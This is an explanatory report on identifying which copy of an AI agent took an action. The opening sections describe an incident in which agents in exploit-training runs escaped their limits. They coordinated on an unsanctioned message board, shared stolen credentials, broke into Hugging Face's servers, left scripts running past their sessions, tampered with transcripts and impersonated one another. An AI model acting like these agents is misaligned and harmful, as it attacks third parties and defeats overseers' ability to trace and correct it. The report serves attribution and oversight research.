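The investigators had two main sources. One was a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. It showed what the agents had posted, usually under names they had chosen themselves, but not which run had made each post. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. To trace a message, the investigators looked for the point in a transcript where an agent had posted it.

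To trace a message to the run that posted it, the investigators had to find the action that put it on the board. Searching for the text wasn't enough. Agents that read the board had other agents' messages in their transcripts, so the same words could appear in hundreds of runs. Once the investigators had found the action, they could confirm the match by comparing it with the message.

To test how complete their transcripts were, the investigators drew a random sample of 100 messages, excluding files, from 7 to 13 July. They then had AI agents search every transcript for the author of each message, and try other methods if the first search failed.

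| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Author and exact action found | 93 |
| Likely author found, but its transcript ends before the message | 3 |
| Author clear, but a reset had erased that part of its transcript | 2 |
| Likely author found, but not the action, for no known reason | 1 |
| Likely author of a script that posted the message | 1 |
| No author found | 1 |

The rows add up to 101, whereas the investigators report six messages with an author but no exact action. They may have counted one message twice. A background script had sent one of the three messages that came after the end of a transcript, so that message would fit two rows.

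The script also shows that a transcript may not record everything a run did. The investigators found the action that had started the script, but the message appeared hours later, after the transcript's last entry. Other agents deliberately left scripts that would post to the board after their own runs had ended. An investigator who considered only the runs active when a message appeared would have ruled out the run responsible for it.

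Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, because one failure in 100 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 5%. They estimate that the transcripts contain a little over 90% of the board's activity, since many transcripts are missing a section or end early.

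The result had been very different on the second visit, when the investigators had only about 285 transcripts. OpenAI had chosen these by searching for signs of the break-in, such as references to Hugging Face's internal systems. In a sample of 100 messages, 15 concerned the attack, and the investigators traced only three of those to particular runs. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly for the same 15 and traced six. It also searched for about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them.

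This was an open-set problem, because most of the true authors were not among the candidates. The two searches also gave different results for the same 15 messages. The first missed half of the authors that the second found, so a failed search was weak evidence that an author was not among the candidates.

For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler search, selecting transcripts of any ExploitGym run between 7 and 13 July that mentioned the main message board, whether or not the run showed signs of the attack. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. The investigators could then trace almost any message. The new search also reduced the risk of missing some kinds of behaviour, as the earlier selection might have, because agents could use the board without doing anything that looked like a break-in.

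The evidence was incomplete because agents had also communicated in other places, though OpenAI estimates that this board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through the package server. OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, after agents had gained powers that might have let them edit or delete entries. Wijk and colleagues found no successful deletions and think that major changes are unlikely. They also found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently only as small tests, but OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see.

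The investigators relied heavily on AI agents for the searching, using about $400,000 in computing credits. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. Wijk and colleagues say they also cannot rule out deliberate deception by the agents. These problems matter less for tracing a message than for judging an agent's motives, because a person can check a proposed match directly against the transcript.

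### When did each action happen?

The transcripts gave only approximate times for the start and end of each run. OpenAI said it could not recover the time of every action with the time and computing power available. The investigators therefore used moments when an agent had happened to learn the time, for instance by asking its computer for the date. They estimated the times of the actions in between by assuming that every transcript entry took equally long. If an agent learned that the time was *t*₁ and, *n* entries later, that it was *t*₂, then the estimated time of the *k*th entry after the first reading is

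*t* = *t*₁ + (*k*/*n*) × (*t*₂ − *t*₁).

Suppose an agent checked the time at 14:00 and again 30 entries later, at 14:10. Spacing the entries evenly puts the twelfth at 14:04. But if the fifth entry was a slow job that took eight minutes, the twelfth happened just before 14:09. The method works well when the agent checks the time often or its actions take similar amounts of time.

The investigators measured the error by hiding one known time, estimating it from the others, and comparing the two. Across about 139,000 tests, the median error was about 12 seconds, 90% of the errors were below about a minute, and 99.8% were below five minutes. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions. Compared with these, the times that agents had read were accurate to within a few seconds, and the times estimated between them were accurate to within a few minutes.

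These figures overstate the method's accuracy for some parts of a run. Known times tend to cluster, so most of the tests came from stretches with other readings nearby. The investigators expect some estimates to be wrong by hours in long stretches without a reading and near the start or end of a transcript. The worst error in their test was about nine hours.

Even with an error of only 12 seconds, a reconstructed time would often be too imprecise to identify a message's author by itself. Agents posted about 63,000 messages, not counting files, between the board's first message and the end of 13 July. That is nearly nine a minute on average, so a window of 12 seconds in either direction would contain three or four messages. The investigators used the text to identify authors and the reconstructed times mainly to put events in order.

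For that purpose the times seem good. They closely match OpenAI's timeline for three important events:

| Event | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| An agent shares Hugging Face credentials | 10 July, about 09:40 | 09:41 |
| A Hugging Face server first reveals internal data | 11 July, about 04:40 | 04:38 |
| An agent first runs commands on a Hugging Face server | 11 July, about 16:00 | 16:07 |

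The agreement helps readers connect the reports, but it is not fully independent because Wijk and colleagues took some technical details from the two companies' timelines. OpenAI does not use the agents' names, but the times suggest that the agent it describes as sharing credentials on 10 July is the one Wijk and colleagues call 38148c. OpenAI says this agent found 14 credentials, while Wijk and colleagues mention two.

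The two accounts differ more over when the message board started. OpenAI dates the first entry after it rebuilt the server to 16:01 on 8 July, while Wijk and colleagues put the first message on the main board at about 23:00. Both may be right, because the agent that started the board had discovered about seven hours earlier that it could create entries there, and had made several as tests. A test entry and a message can look the same in a server's log, but the agent's transcript shows which one it meant to write.

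### Names that agents choose

Agents on the board chose the names they signed messages with, and nothing prevented two of them from using the same one. On their first visits, the investigators were not sure that a name always meant the same agent. They became more confident after they traced messages to transcripts and found that a name usually belonged to one run. Because that confidence came from the transcripts, the names were not independent evidence of who wrote a message.

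Many names came from the agents' tasks. The agent that started the main board called itself PHASEONE10841, after the program it had to attack and the number of the flaw. A second agent with the same task also called itself PHASEONE, but with a different ending to distinguish itself from the first. OpenAI removed that ending from the published report. When the investigators saw "PHASEONE", it was usually part of the second agent's name, but they took it for a phase of some joint project until their third visit.

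A name based on a task narrows the search to the runs that had that task, but there could be several. Three agents called themselves 23619B, 23619E and 23619F, and the investigators believe that the number identifies a task they shared. Only the last letter distinguishes the runs, so a reader who dropped it or an agent that mistyped it would merge their histories.

Early on 13 July, one of the agents reported that it had confused two names, posted as another agent, and set off an action by accident. An investigator who trusted the name on that message would have blamed the wrong run. The transcript of the agent that posted it would be better evidence, if the relevant part had survived.

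Resets caused a different kind of error. The two sampled messages affected both came from one agent, which had lost part of its transcript. The reset had returned its context to an earlier state but left its messages on the board. The agent later found them and wrote in its reasoning that it did not remember sending them. If the investigators had been able to question it, it might have honestly denied writing them, like the restored copy in the e-mail case.

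### Signatures without a root of trust

After the accidental impersonation, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. An agent calling itself CDA23 posted a public key, which others could use to check that later messages came from a holder of the matching secret key. Other agents adopted the scheme within the hour. By the end of 13 July, at least 19 agents had posted keys and signed a total of 429 messages. They seem to have done this mainly to show who had authorised important steps, such as starting or stopping a shared operation.

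The scheme tied each message to a key, but nobody confirmed that a key belonged to the agent that had previously used a given name. An agent called JAN183411 had been a leading coordinator of the attack, and its run ended early on 12 July. If another agent had posted a key under that name the next day, its signatures would have passed every check. The scheme had no root of trust, a party that everyone already trusted and that could confirm which agent owned which key. OpenAI could have filled that role, but it had never approved the board.

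Such signatures help investigators link messages. If only one run controls a key, every message signed with it comes from that run, so identifying the author of one message identifies the author of the rest. Investigators still need to match a message to a transcript to learn which run that was. CDA23's key signed 90 messages, more than any other key, but Wijk and colleagues did not find the run behind it. The run was missing from their first set of transcripts, and they did not have time to look for it in the larger set.

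At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature, which made the signature no more secure than a name. Agents that found the board after 13 July posted many more signed messages, but those fell outside the period the investigators examined.

### Who started the attack?

Knowing which run took an action did not always show where the idea came from. The agent 38148c shared the credentials on 10 July and, the next morning, found the first way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal internal data. But a day earlier, another agent, PHASEONE10841, had used the board to suggest looking for Hugging Face credentials. 38148c's reasoning also mentions reporting to "MARB", so Wijk and colleagues think, though they are not certain, that it was following an assignment from a third agent, MARB051.

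JAN183411 then became the first agent to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, and it later assigned work to others. The second PHASEONE agent had sent hundreds of assignments for related projects, though it was not one of the main organisers of the break-in. In a random sample of 30 runs, nine had at some point received work that originated with that agent, directly or through other agents. The investigators could follow these chains because they had traced both who wrote a message and who read it.

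A search for one responsible copy would therefore have missed most of what happened. If OpenAI had found and stopped 38148c on 10 July, just after it shared the credentials, hundreds of other agents could still have used the credentials from the board.

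## How can an instance prove to an outsider which one it is?

The people who investigated the Hugging Face attack could search OpenAI's transcripts for a message's author, but an outsider normally has only the messages. Suppose a hotel negotiates a group rate with a company's booking agent on Monday, and an agent with the same name writes on Tuesday to accept the offer. The company runs a thousand copies of this agent, and the hotel wants to know whether the same copy sent both days' messages. The name doesn't help, since any copy or impostor can use it. A secret key is better evidence, as long as only one copy has it.

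### Signatures and certificates

Before it can sign anything, a program generates a pair of numbers. It keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. Computing the public key from the private key is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to go back. To sign a message *m*, the program combines *m* with the private key to produce another number, the signature *s*. The recipient then runs a test,

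Verify(public key, *m*, *s*),

which succeeds only if the signer had the matching private key and nobody has changed the message since.

The hotel can use this without help from the company. On Monday the agent sends its public key along with its offer. On Tuesday the hotel sends a new random number and asks for a signature on that number together with the acceptance. Someone who only recorded Monday's messages can't produce that signature. If the signature matches Monday's public key, whoever accepted the offer has the same private key as whoever made it. The hotel has then linked the two messages without naming the instance. The agents' own signatures on OpenAI's package server also linked messages without naming the instance.

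A certificate links a run's public key to its name. It is a short statement, signed with the company's own key, that a certain public key belongs to, for example, run 4821 of the company's booking agent until 14:15 on Tuesday. The hotel checks the company's signature on the certificate, then the run's signature on the message. It can get the company's public key from the company's website, whose identity web browsers already check through certificates from authorities that browser makers trust. The certificate proves that the company vouched for the run's key, but the company may have been careless or dishonest when it did so.

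### An identifier for every instance

Chan and colleagues want operators to give every instance an ID that outsiders can check. The ID would contain an identifier for the system, another for the instance, and a set of attributes, which are any information that might help someone decide how to deal with the instance, such as its standing instructions or the instance that created it. Some attributes would apply to more than one instance, so a hotel dealing with an instance might learn that it malfunctioned an hour ago and that every copy of its version is easy to hijack. For a first version of the ID, Chan and colleagues suggest including documentation of the system, a database of incidents, and links to ancestor and descendant instances.

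An ID is useful only if it is hard to fake, and Chan and colleagues consider three attacks. Someone could alter the ID on its way to the hotel, forge an ID in the company's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different instance. The encryption that websites already use prevents alteration, and the company's signature prevents forgery. To stop people from moving a genuine ID to another instance, they would bind it to each output, much as the C2PA standard binds signed information about origin to a photograph. This last protection matters most for telling copies apart, but it is also the weakest, because the binding software has to identify which instance produced the output.

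Operators have little reason to give their agents IDs on their own, so others would have to press them. A government could require IDs for large financial transactions. A website could limit the number of requests from agents without IDs, which would hardly affect human visitors. Chan and colleagues compare this with the spread of encrypted websites, which became normal without central enforcement after browsers began to warn people about unencrypted ones. They recommend only limited experiments for now, and they want agents without IDs to keep some access to services.

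Chan and colleagues use the example of a telephone scam to show what IDs would add. A user's agent starts several helpers through different AI companies, and each helper phones victims. The telephone company stores the helper's ID with the record of each call, and the police follow the links from the helpers to the first agent and its user. They concede that the police could often find the user by tracing network addresses, though it would take longer. A scammer could also choose an AI company that doesn't issue IDs, unless the telephone company refused calls without them.

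Even an honest system would have gaps. A user can paste an old conversation into a new instance, which then has no link to the original. An ID's owner can lend it. Chan and colleagues also tentatively suggest that an instance reloaded from a saved state should keep its old ID. That works when there is one continuation, but if a user reloads the same state twice, two instances share an ID, which breaks their own rule that branches need separate ones. The alternative they mention, a new ID linked to the old one, is clearly better for attribution.

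### What current schemes name

The schemes that companies and standards groups are developing mostly identify something larger than a run. One example is Web Bot Auth, which Meunier and Major (2026) set out for the IETF in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*. The agent signs each web request, and the request's headers include the signature, its creation and expiry times, a key identifier, and usually an address where the website can find the public key. A signature is much harder to imitate than the name a browser or bot gives for itself. But the private key belongs to the agent's provider, and Meunier and Major say it should stand for a role, a company or an automated service, such as "news-aggregator-bot". The hotel would learn that the request came from the company's booking service.

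An operator could use the same scheme to name runs. Meunier and Major recommend a separate key pair for each automated client, and an operator could treat each run as a client. However, they advise websites to limit how many keys they accept from one directory, which could be awkward for a company with a thousand runs. The scheme also allows the agent to sign additional headers, so it would be simpler to put a run identifier in one of those. As with the mail service's log, the harness would have to write the identifier.

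Workload identity, which companies use to let their own programs identify one another, has a similar limit. In SPIFFE, an open standard for it, software on the machine checks facts such as the program's container before giving it a short-lived certificate that carries its name. Copies that match the same description get the same name. The operator can include a run number in the name, but the software then has to tell the runs apart, which it can't do if several share one process.

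The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still deciding how to approach agent identity. Its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), asked for comments on a possible project and received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). The paper favours adapting existing standards, including SPIFFE, according to Plushcap's *Everything you should know about NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*. In August, NIST advised organisations to give agents their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them. When an agent works through an employee's account, the logs may not show which actions the employee asked for and which the agent chose, a common problem described in Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi firm explores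 security concerns* (2026). Separate agent credentials would fix that, but they wouldn't distinguish copies that share an agent's identity.

Other proposals focus on the user behind the agent. The IETF's *AIP* (2026), a draft protocol, uses one token to identify the agent and another to show which named person authorised it. *Agent Authentication Protocol* (Shonibare, 2026) separates the operator's identity, the user's delegation of authority, and the user's consent to a particular task. Of these, the consent comes closest to identifying a run, but a task may take several runs, and a run may cover several tasks. *Agent Passport System (APS)* (Pidlisnyi, 2026) adds signed receipts for actions, and chains of delegation in which no agent can pass on more authority than it received.

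Two newer schemes are meant to make identification routine on the web. Agent Name Service, which the Linux Foundation has taken on, uses the internet's domain name system, according to the website analytics company Fullstory. A domain name by itself identifies whoever controls it, and many copies can work under one name. The Personal Agent Protocol, known as Poppy and developed by Sierra and Meta, lets an agent arriving at a company's website identify itself and find out what it may do there. Fullstory reports that Poppy is on for all users of Meta's Muse agent and that Shopify has enabled it for all its merchants.

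| Scheme | What it identifies | Can it identify one run? |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | A provider or one of its services | Only if the provider adds a run identifier or separate keys |
| SPIFFE | A program, as its operator describes it | Only if each run is a separate workload with its own name |
| NIST's August advice | An agent, with its user or operator | The advice leaves this open |
| AIP | An agent and the person who authorised it | Only if the operator treats each run as a separate agent |
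| Agent Name Service | Probably a service under a domain name | Not from the domain name alone |
| Personal Agent Protocol | The agent that visits a website | Fullstory mentions no run identifier |

### Giving each run its own key

A company that wants to name runs can issue the keys itself. When the harness starts run 4821, for example, a separate signing program creates a key pair for it. The private key stays in that program, outside the model's context and any files the run can read. Otherwise the key could end up in a transcript, or an attacker's message could cause the model to reveal it.

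The signing program sends the public key to the company's certificate issuer. The issuer looks up run 4821 in the system that starts runs, to confirm that it exists and find where it is running, and checks that the request came from there. This check binds the key to the run, so a hijacked copy can't get a certificate in another copy's name. The certificate contains the run's number, its parent if it has one, and an expiry time, perhaps 15 minutes away. The issuer logs all this so that the company can later use the certificate to find the run's transcript.

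The signing program adds the run number to each message to the hotel and signs the result. Every 15 minutes until the run ends, the program creates a new key and obtains a new certificate with the same run number. The hotel can therefore recognise the run on Tuesday even though its key has changed many times since Monday.

An old signature is still useful after its certificate expires only if the hotel can show when it received the message. Someone who obtained the key a month later could sign a false acceptance and put Tuesday's date on it. The hotel can protect itself by having an independent service sign and date a hash of the message when it arrives.

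A signature proves only that the signer had the key, so the company's precautions have to connect the key to the run. An attacker who hijacks the run doesn't need to steal the key, because the signing program will sign what the hijacked run writes. The signature then correctly identifies the run, even though the attacker made the decision. AIP leaves the prevention of such attacks to others and provides only a way to revoke the agent once somebody notices.

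### When two copies have the same key

Suppose the company saves the complete state of run 4821 at 14:00, including the signing program, and restores it on two machines at 14:05. Both copies now have the same private key and certificate, which is valid until 14:15. One accepts the hotel's rate and the other rejects it. Both signatures pass the hotel's test, and both certificates name run 4821. The hotel can't tell which copy wrote which message, and neither can the company unless its other records distinguish the two machines.

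Restoring a saved state can also expose the key. Ristenpart and Yilek (2010) studied this in *When Good Randomness Goes Bad*, years before anyone ran AI agents in virtual machines (simulated computers that an operator can save and restore whole). The saved state includes the state of the random number generator, so two restored machines may draw the same "random" numbers. They used this weakness to recover a server's private key for DSA, an older signature method. DSA needs a new secret number *k* for each signature. If *h* is the hash of the message, *x* the private key, and *r* a public value computed from *k*, the signature includes

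*s* = (*h* + *xr*) / *k*,

where all the arithmetic is modulo a fixed prime number. If two copies sign different messages with the same *k*, *r* is the same in both signatures, and anyone who sees them can compute

*k* = (*h*₁ − *h*₂) / (*s*₁ − *s*₂) and then *x* = (*s*₁*k* − *h*₁) / *r*.

Two copies would therefore have revealed their private key to any recipient who compared their messages. Ed25519, a newer method that appears in Meunier and Major's examples, avoids this by computing *k* from the message and the private key. But random numbers still matter when a restored copy creates a new key. If both copies use the same saved random number generator, they may create the same key, so the signing program should first collect fresh randomness from outside the saved state.

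Theft has the same effect as copying, since the thief can sign with the stolen key. Short-lived keys limit the damage. If a theft is equally likely at any time during a key's life, the thief has on average half of that life left. The example key in Meunier and Major's draft is valid for 30 days. At one message every 100 seconds, a thief could send about 13,000 messages in the average 15 days remaining, compared with four or five with a 15-minute key.

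This protection disappears if the old key is enough to obtain a new one, because the thief or the second copy could renew indefinitely. The issuer should accept each key for renewal only once, treat a second request as a sign that two parties have it, and suspend the run until somebody finds out which copy is the right one. This would expose the restored copies in the example by 14:15, but the hotel would already have the contradictory answers.

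Hardware can make keys harder to copy. Some machines have a security chip that creates a private key and never releases it. A thief who copies the machine's files doesn't get the key, and a saved state restored on another machine can't use it. The chip can also sign an attestation, which is a statement about the software that the machine has loaded. The chip's manufacturer vouches for the chip's own key.

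But two copies restored on the original machine can both ask the chip to sign. The attestation won't distinguish them, because they and the other thousand copies all run the same software. It can show the hotel that it is dealing with the company's real booking software on a genuine chip. That guarantee also depends on the chip keeping its keys secret. In 2018, researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel processors in an attack they named Foreshadow.

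A counter protects better against duplicates. If the chip adds one to a counter before each signature and includes the new value in what it signs, two copies on one machine can't produce the same number, though the hotel still won't know which copy used which number. The signing program can also include a hash of the last message it exchanged with the hotel. If the copies send different replies, the hotel can see that the run has split, as an auditor could with Hood's chain. It still needs the company's records to find out which machine sent which reply.

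### When one party has many keys

A user can also make one agent look like many. She might start fifty instances, each with its own valid key, to claim fifty introductory discounts or write fifty reviews. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack, after *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002). Creating a key takes almost no effort, so signatures alone don't prevent this.

Douceur considered whether participants in a network could detect false identities without a central authority, for instance by making each identity solve a demanding puzzle. A party with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as ten participants. If the puzzles don't all come at the same time, it can solve them one after another and pass as any number. He concluded that some authority has to vouch for identities, except under unrealistic assumptions.

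For AI agents, even an honest authority may not solve the problem. If one user runs fifty instances, the company could properly certify each as a separate run. But a shop that gives one discount per customer needs to know that the instances share a user, and a certificate for a run doesn't show that. The operator could enforce the limit itself or certify that the shop has not yet served this user.

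### What a lasting identifier gives away

An identifier that helps the hotel recognise an agent also helps the hotel, and anyone it shares data with, track the agent's user. Chan and colleagues compare this with the cookies that track people between websites. An agent that works for one person for months would reveal a lot about her preferences, even if its ID never included her name. Advertisers or political campaigns could then try to influence her through her agent. A government could force the operator to disclose who she is, and a thief could steal the operator's list of users.

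Web Bot Auth protects users by limiting what it identifies. Meunier and Major forbid keys tied to a particular person and advise operators to replace keys and avoid long-lived identifiers. All of a provider's customers can therefore look alike, which also makes the scheme weak at identifying individual runs.

Another approach gives the agent a different pseudonym at each site. The IETF's *PACT* (2026), a draft protocol, includes such pairwise identifiers, an idea it takes from the OpenID Connect login standard. An operator can compute them as

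pseudonym = F(secret, site),

where F is a hash function that nobody can reproduce without the secret. The hotel sees the same pseudonym on Monday and Tuesday, while the bank sees a different one. The hotel and the bank can no longer discover from the identifiers that they are dealing with the same faulty agent, although a card number or the timing of a payment might still show it. They have to report the problem to the operator, which can compute both pseudonyms and connect them. If the secret belongs to the user, the pseudonym follows her from one run to the next, so an operator that wants to identify runs needs a new secret for each.

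Anonymous credentials let an agent prove that it has a valid credential from an approved operator without showing which credential it is, and not even the operator can connect two uses. That would be enough for a website that only wanted to exclude unapproved agents, but nobody could use the credential to trace the run after an incident.

A compromise is to reveal only those who misuse the credential. *How to Win the Clonewars* (Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues, 2006) describes a credential that its holder can use anonymously a fixed number of times in each period. If somebody copies the credential and the copies together exceed the limit, they have to reuse a token, and the two uses of that token can reveal the holder. This would not help the hotel if the two restored copies each sent one message, with different tokens, and together stayed within the limit.

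The law can also determine when a user's identity is revealed. Arbel and colleagues compare this to a card payment, where the shop checks that the card is valid and the bank keeps the customer's identity private unless legal process compels disclosure. Investigators can then get the user's name if the operator has kept it and is under the jurisdiction of a court they can use. The victim has to wait for this process, and the same agent may defraud others in the meantime.

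### Making a company responsible

Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the "Algorithmic Corporation" or A-corp, that would make it less important to know which copy acted. Humans would own the A-corp and AIs would run it, and it could own property, make contracts and appear in court in its own name. When an owner sets one up, an AI manager receives a master key and can issue tokens with narrower powers to other instances. In their example, one instance may inspect network settings but not change them, while another may spend up to $100. A bank would check the signature against a public registry, and investigators could trace the tokens back to the A-corp and its owner.

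The A-corp would be responsible for whatever its keys authorised, and it could not avoid that responsibility by arguing that one instance had exceeded its instructions. If the two restored copies of run 4821 worked for an A-corp, both their answers would count as the A-corp's, so the hotel would know whom to sue. The A-corp would still need its own records to find which copy was at fault, because two copies that share a token produce the same signature.

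Arbel and colleagues also expect A-corps to become the lasting units that thick identity requires. AIs need money and computing power for almost anything, so a manager would avoid sharing its key with an AI that might spend the A-corp's resources on something else. A-corps with poor judgement would run out of money, and those that survived would tend to act like single agents. Human firms work in a similar way, but nobody has tried this with AIs. Arbel and colleagues offer an interactive simulation in which language models respond to changing penalties. This is some evidence that models take penalties into account, but it doesn't show that groups of copies would organise themselves as the theory predicts.

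Some critics say that AIs have no desires for a penalty to frustrate. Arbel and colleagues reply that a penalty only has to change the behaviour of a system that pursues goals. That seems right, though a short run that ends before the court acts may have no reason to care. Others fear that an AI would behave well until it had gathered enough resources to cause serious harm. Arbel and colleagues say that A-corps would at least keep those resources where a court could seize them, and that other A-corps would have an interest in stopping the AI. But a court can seize assets only after it learns of the danger, which may be too late. Arbel and colleagues also address the worry that A-corps would come to own much of the economy, answering that governments could tax and regulate them.

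They want the credential to conceal the owner from the other party in ordinary dealings, but they also want public records of who owns each A-corp. If anyone can search those records, the hotel can look up the owner without going to court. Websites could also track the owner's business, because an A-corp would present the same identifier in every transaction.

Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, so owners would normally risk only what they had invested. An owner could put very little money into an A-corp, let it commit fraud, and start another. Courts can hold owners personally liable in such cases, and registration would cost money, but a profitable fraud might easily cover it. Voluntary adoption would miss the people most likely to cause harm, so Arbel and colleagues would eventually require agents to register and businesses to check the agents' credentials. Humans acting for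 themselves would face no new checks, so someone who runs a model on her own computer could pass its actions off as her own, and the hotel would have no reason to ask for an A-corp's credentials.

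## How do several weak clues add up to an identification?

When no log records which run took an action, an investigator may still have a few clues that each fit many copies, such as the hour of a message, the customer it concerned or the data centre it came from. Whether these are enough to identify the run depends on how many copies fit each clue, how much the clues overlap, and whether the true source is among the candidates. Statisticians worked out how to combine such clues decades ago to match records about people. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from studies that identified people in supposedly anonymous data.

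### Counting in bits

A clue that fits a fraction *f* of the candidate set gives

−log₂ *f*

bits of identifying information. A clue that fits half the candidates gives one bit, one that fits a quarter gives two, and one that fits one in a thousand gives about ten. The logarithm turns multiplication into addition. If a quarter of the copies fit one clue and half of those also fit another, an eighth fit both, and together the clues give 2 + 1 = 3 bits.

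The same question can yield a lot of information or very little, depending on the answer. If 90% of a company's copies write to customers in English and one in 500 writes in Welsh, learning that the source wrote in English gives 0.15 bits, while learning that it wrote in Welsh gives 9 bits.

Singling out one of *N* candidates takes about log₂ *N* bits of information, which is 10.2 bits for 1,200 copies and 19.9 for a million. In *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019) give a figure of 33 bits for the world's population. Each doubling of the candidate set adds one bit, so a million candidates require about twice as much information as 1,200, even though there are over 800 times as many.

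These figures are a minimum for a safe identification. If the clues give *b* bits, the average number of innocent candidates that also fit is (*N* − 1)/2ᵇ. With exactly log₂ *N* bits, the average is about one. Reducing it to 0.05 takes another 4.3 bits, so an investigator with 1,200 copies should want about 14.5 bits, rather than 10.2, before relying on a match.

### Four clues among 1,200 copies

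Suppose a company runs 1,200 copies of one model and knows that one of them sent a customer false bank details. The harness's log is lost, but the company has four clues.

| Clue about the source | Copies that fit | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| It ran in the Dublin data centre | 1 in 8 | 3.0 |
| It served Irish customers | 1 in 10 | 3.3 |
| It had used the refund tool that day | 1 in 5 | 2.3 |
| It was running at 14:10 | 1 in 4 | 2.0 |
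| All four, if the clues are independent | 1 in 1,600 | 10.6 |

The clues are independent if knowing that a copy fits some of them doesn't change the chance that it fits another. In that case they give 10.6 bits, slightly more than the 10.2 that seem to be needed to pick out one copy from 1,200. But each of the 1,199 innocent copies still has a 1 in 1,600 chance of fitting every clue, so on average about 0.75 innocent copies will fit. There is a 47% chance that no innocent copy fits, a 35% chance that one does, and a 17% chance that two or more do.

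If the investigator picks one of the matching copies at random, she is certainly right when only the source matches, right half the time when one innocent copy also matches, and so on. Averaged over all the possibilities, with λ as the average number of innocent matches, her chance of being right is

(1 − e^−λ)/λ,

which is about 70% when λ is 0.75. That is her chance before she searches. If she checks all 1,200 copies and finds only one match, she has found the source, provided the clues are correct. If she finds three, she knows that a random pick would be right only a third of the time.

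Checking a single copy is riskier. Suppose a manager picks run 512 arbitrarily, and it fits all four clues. Before the check, the odds against run 512 being the source were 1,199 to 1. A fit is 1,600 times as likely for the source as for an innocent copy, so the odds become 1,600 to 1,199 in favour, or a 57% chance that it is the source. This is lower than 70% because an arbitrary copy is more likely to fit when many copies do.

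The manager can't conclude that run 512 has a one in 1,600 chance of being innocent just because only one innocent copy in 1,600 would fit the clues. Lawyers call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy. It ignores the base rate, which is how likely run 512 was to be the source before anyone looked at the clues. There are 1,199 other copies, and each is another chance for an innocent copy to fit by coincidence.

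Suppose the company runs every copy that serves Irish customers in Dublin. The first clue then follows from the second and adds no information, so the investigator was wrong to count its 3 bits. The other three clues together fit one copy in 200. About six innocent copies now fit, and the chance that a randomly chosen match is the right one falls from 70% to about 17%.

To avoid this mistake, she should measure each new clue only among the copies that fit the earlier ones. An eighth of the copies run in Dublin, and a tenth both run in Dublin and serve Irish customers. So 80% of the Dublin copies fit the second clue, and it adds only 0.3 bits to the first. If the company still has records of each copy's customers, tools and machine, she can count the copies that fit every clue without assuming the clues are independent.

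Clues about copies often overlap because operators start and configure copies in batches. Wijk and colleagues found that a large fraction of the agents in two batches with different start times stopped at the same time early on 12 July. An investigator who knew that an agent stopped then could infer a good deal about when it had started, so she would overstate her evidence if she treated the two times as separate clues.

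### How identifiable are people?

The best-known result about people comes from *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000). Sweeney used summary tables from the 1990 US census to estimate that 87% of the population, or 216 million of 248 million people, had a unique combination of five-digit postcode, sex and full date of birth. None of these three facts alone identifies anyone in an ordinary postcode.

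Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated Sweeney's calculation and got 61% for 1990 and 63.3% for 2000. He could not explain why his results differed from hers because he lacked details of her data collection and analysis, but he suspected the cause was the way the 1990 census tabulated ages by postcode.

Sweeney's counting rule probably explains much of the difference. For each age group in a postcode, she compared the number of people with the number of possible combinations of birth date and sex. There are 365 × 2 × 6 = 4,380 combinations for people aged 19 to 24, so if a postcode had no more than 4,380 people of that age, she counted all of them as likely to be unique. But in a large group, some people will usually share a combination even when there are enough for everyone. If 4,000 people fall at random into 4,380 combinations,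 each person has only about a 40% chance of having one to themselves.

Golle allowed for such coincidences. If *n* people in a postcode have the same sex and year of birth, and births are equally likely on every day of the year, the chance that one of them has a birthday nobody else in the group has is

(364/365)ⁿ⁻¹.

For people under 50, the median size of such a group was about 200, which gives 58%. Most of this uniqueness depends on knowing the day of birth. With only the year, 0.2% of Americans were unique in their postcode, and with the month and year, 4.2% were.

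John D. Cook's *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* puts postcode, sex and birth date together at 29.7 bits, using the acknowledged simplification that they are independent. Singling out one American takes between 28 and 29 bits, but having more than that does not guarantee that everyone is unique. If each of the 281 million Americans in 2000 fell at random into one of 2^29.7 equally likely combinations, only about 72% would have a combination to themselves. Golle's figure is lower still, partly because people are not spread evenly. A postcode gives fewer bits about someone in a crowded university town than about someone in a village.

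A unique combination of details identifies a person only if it can be matched to a second list that includes names. Sweeney later tried to name real volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, which publishes participants' DNA data. Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013) reports that about 579 of the 1,130 volunteers had given their postcode, birth date and sex. Using voter rolls and other public records, Sweeney named 241 of them, or 42%, and the project confirmed that 97% of the names were right if nicknames counted. Similarly, an investigator of AI agents can trace a unique combination of clues to a run only if some record lists the runs with those details.

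Demographic facts are few, but records of behaviour can contain hundreds of details about one person. In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 unnamed subscribers for a data-mining contest. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, tested how much someone would need to know about a subscriber to find her record. They took a few ratings and dates from a record, added errors, and had a program search the dataset for the best match.

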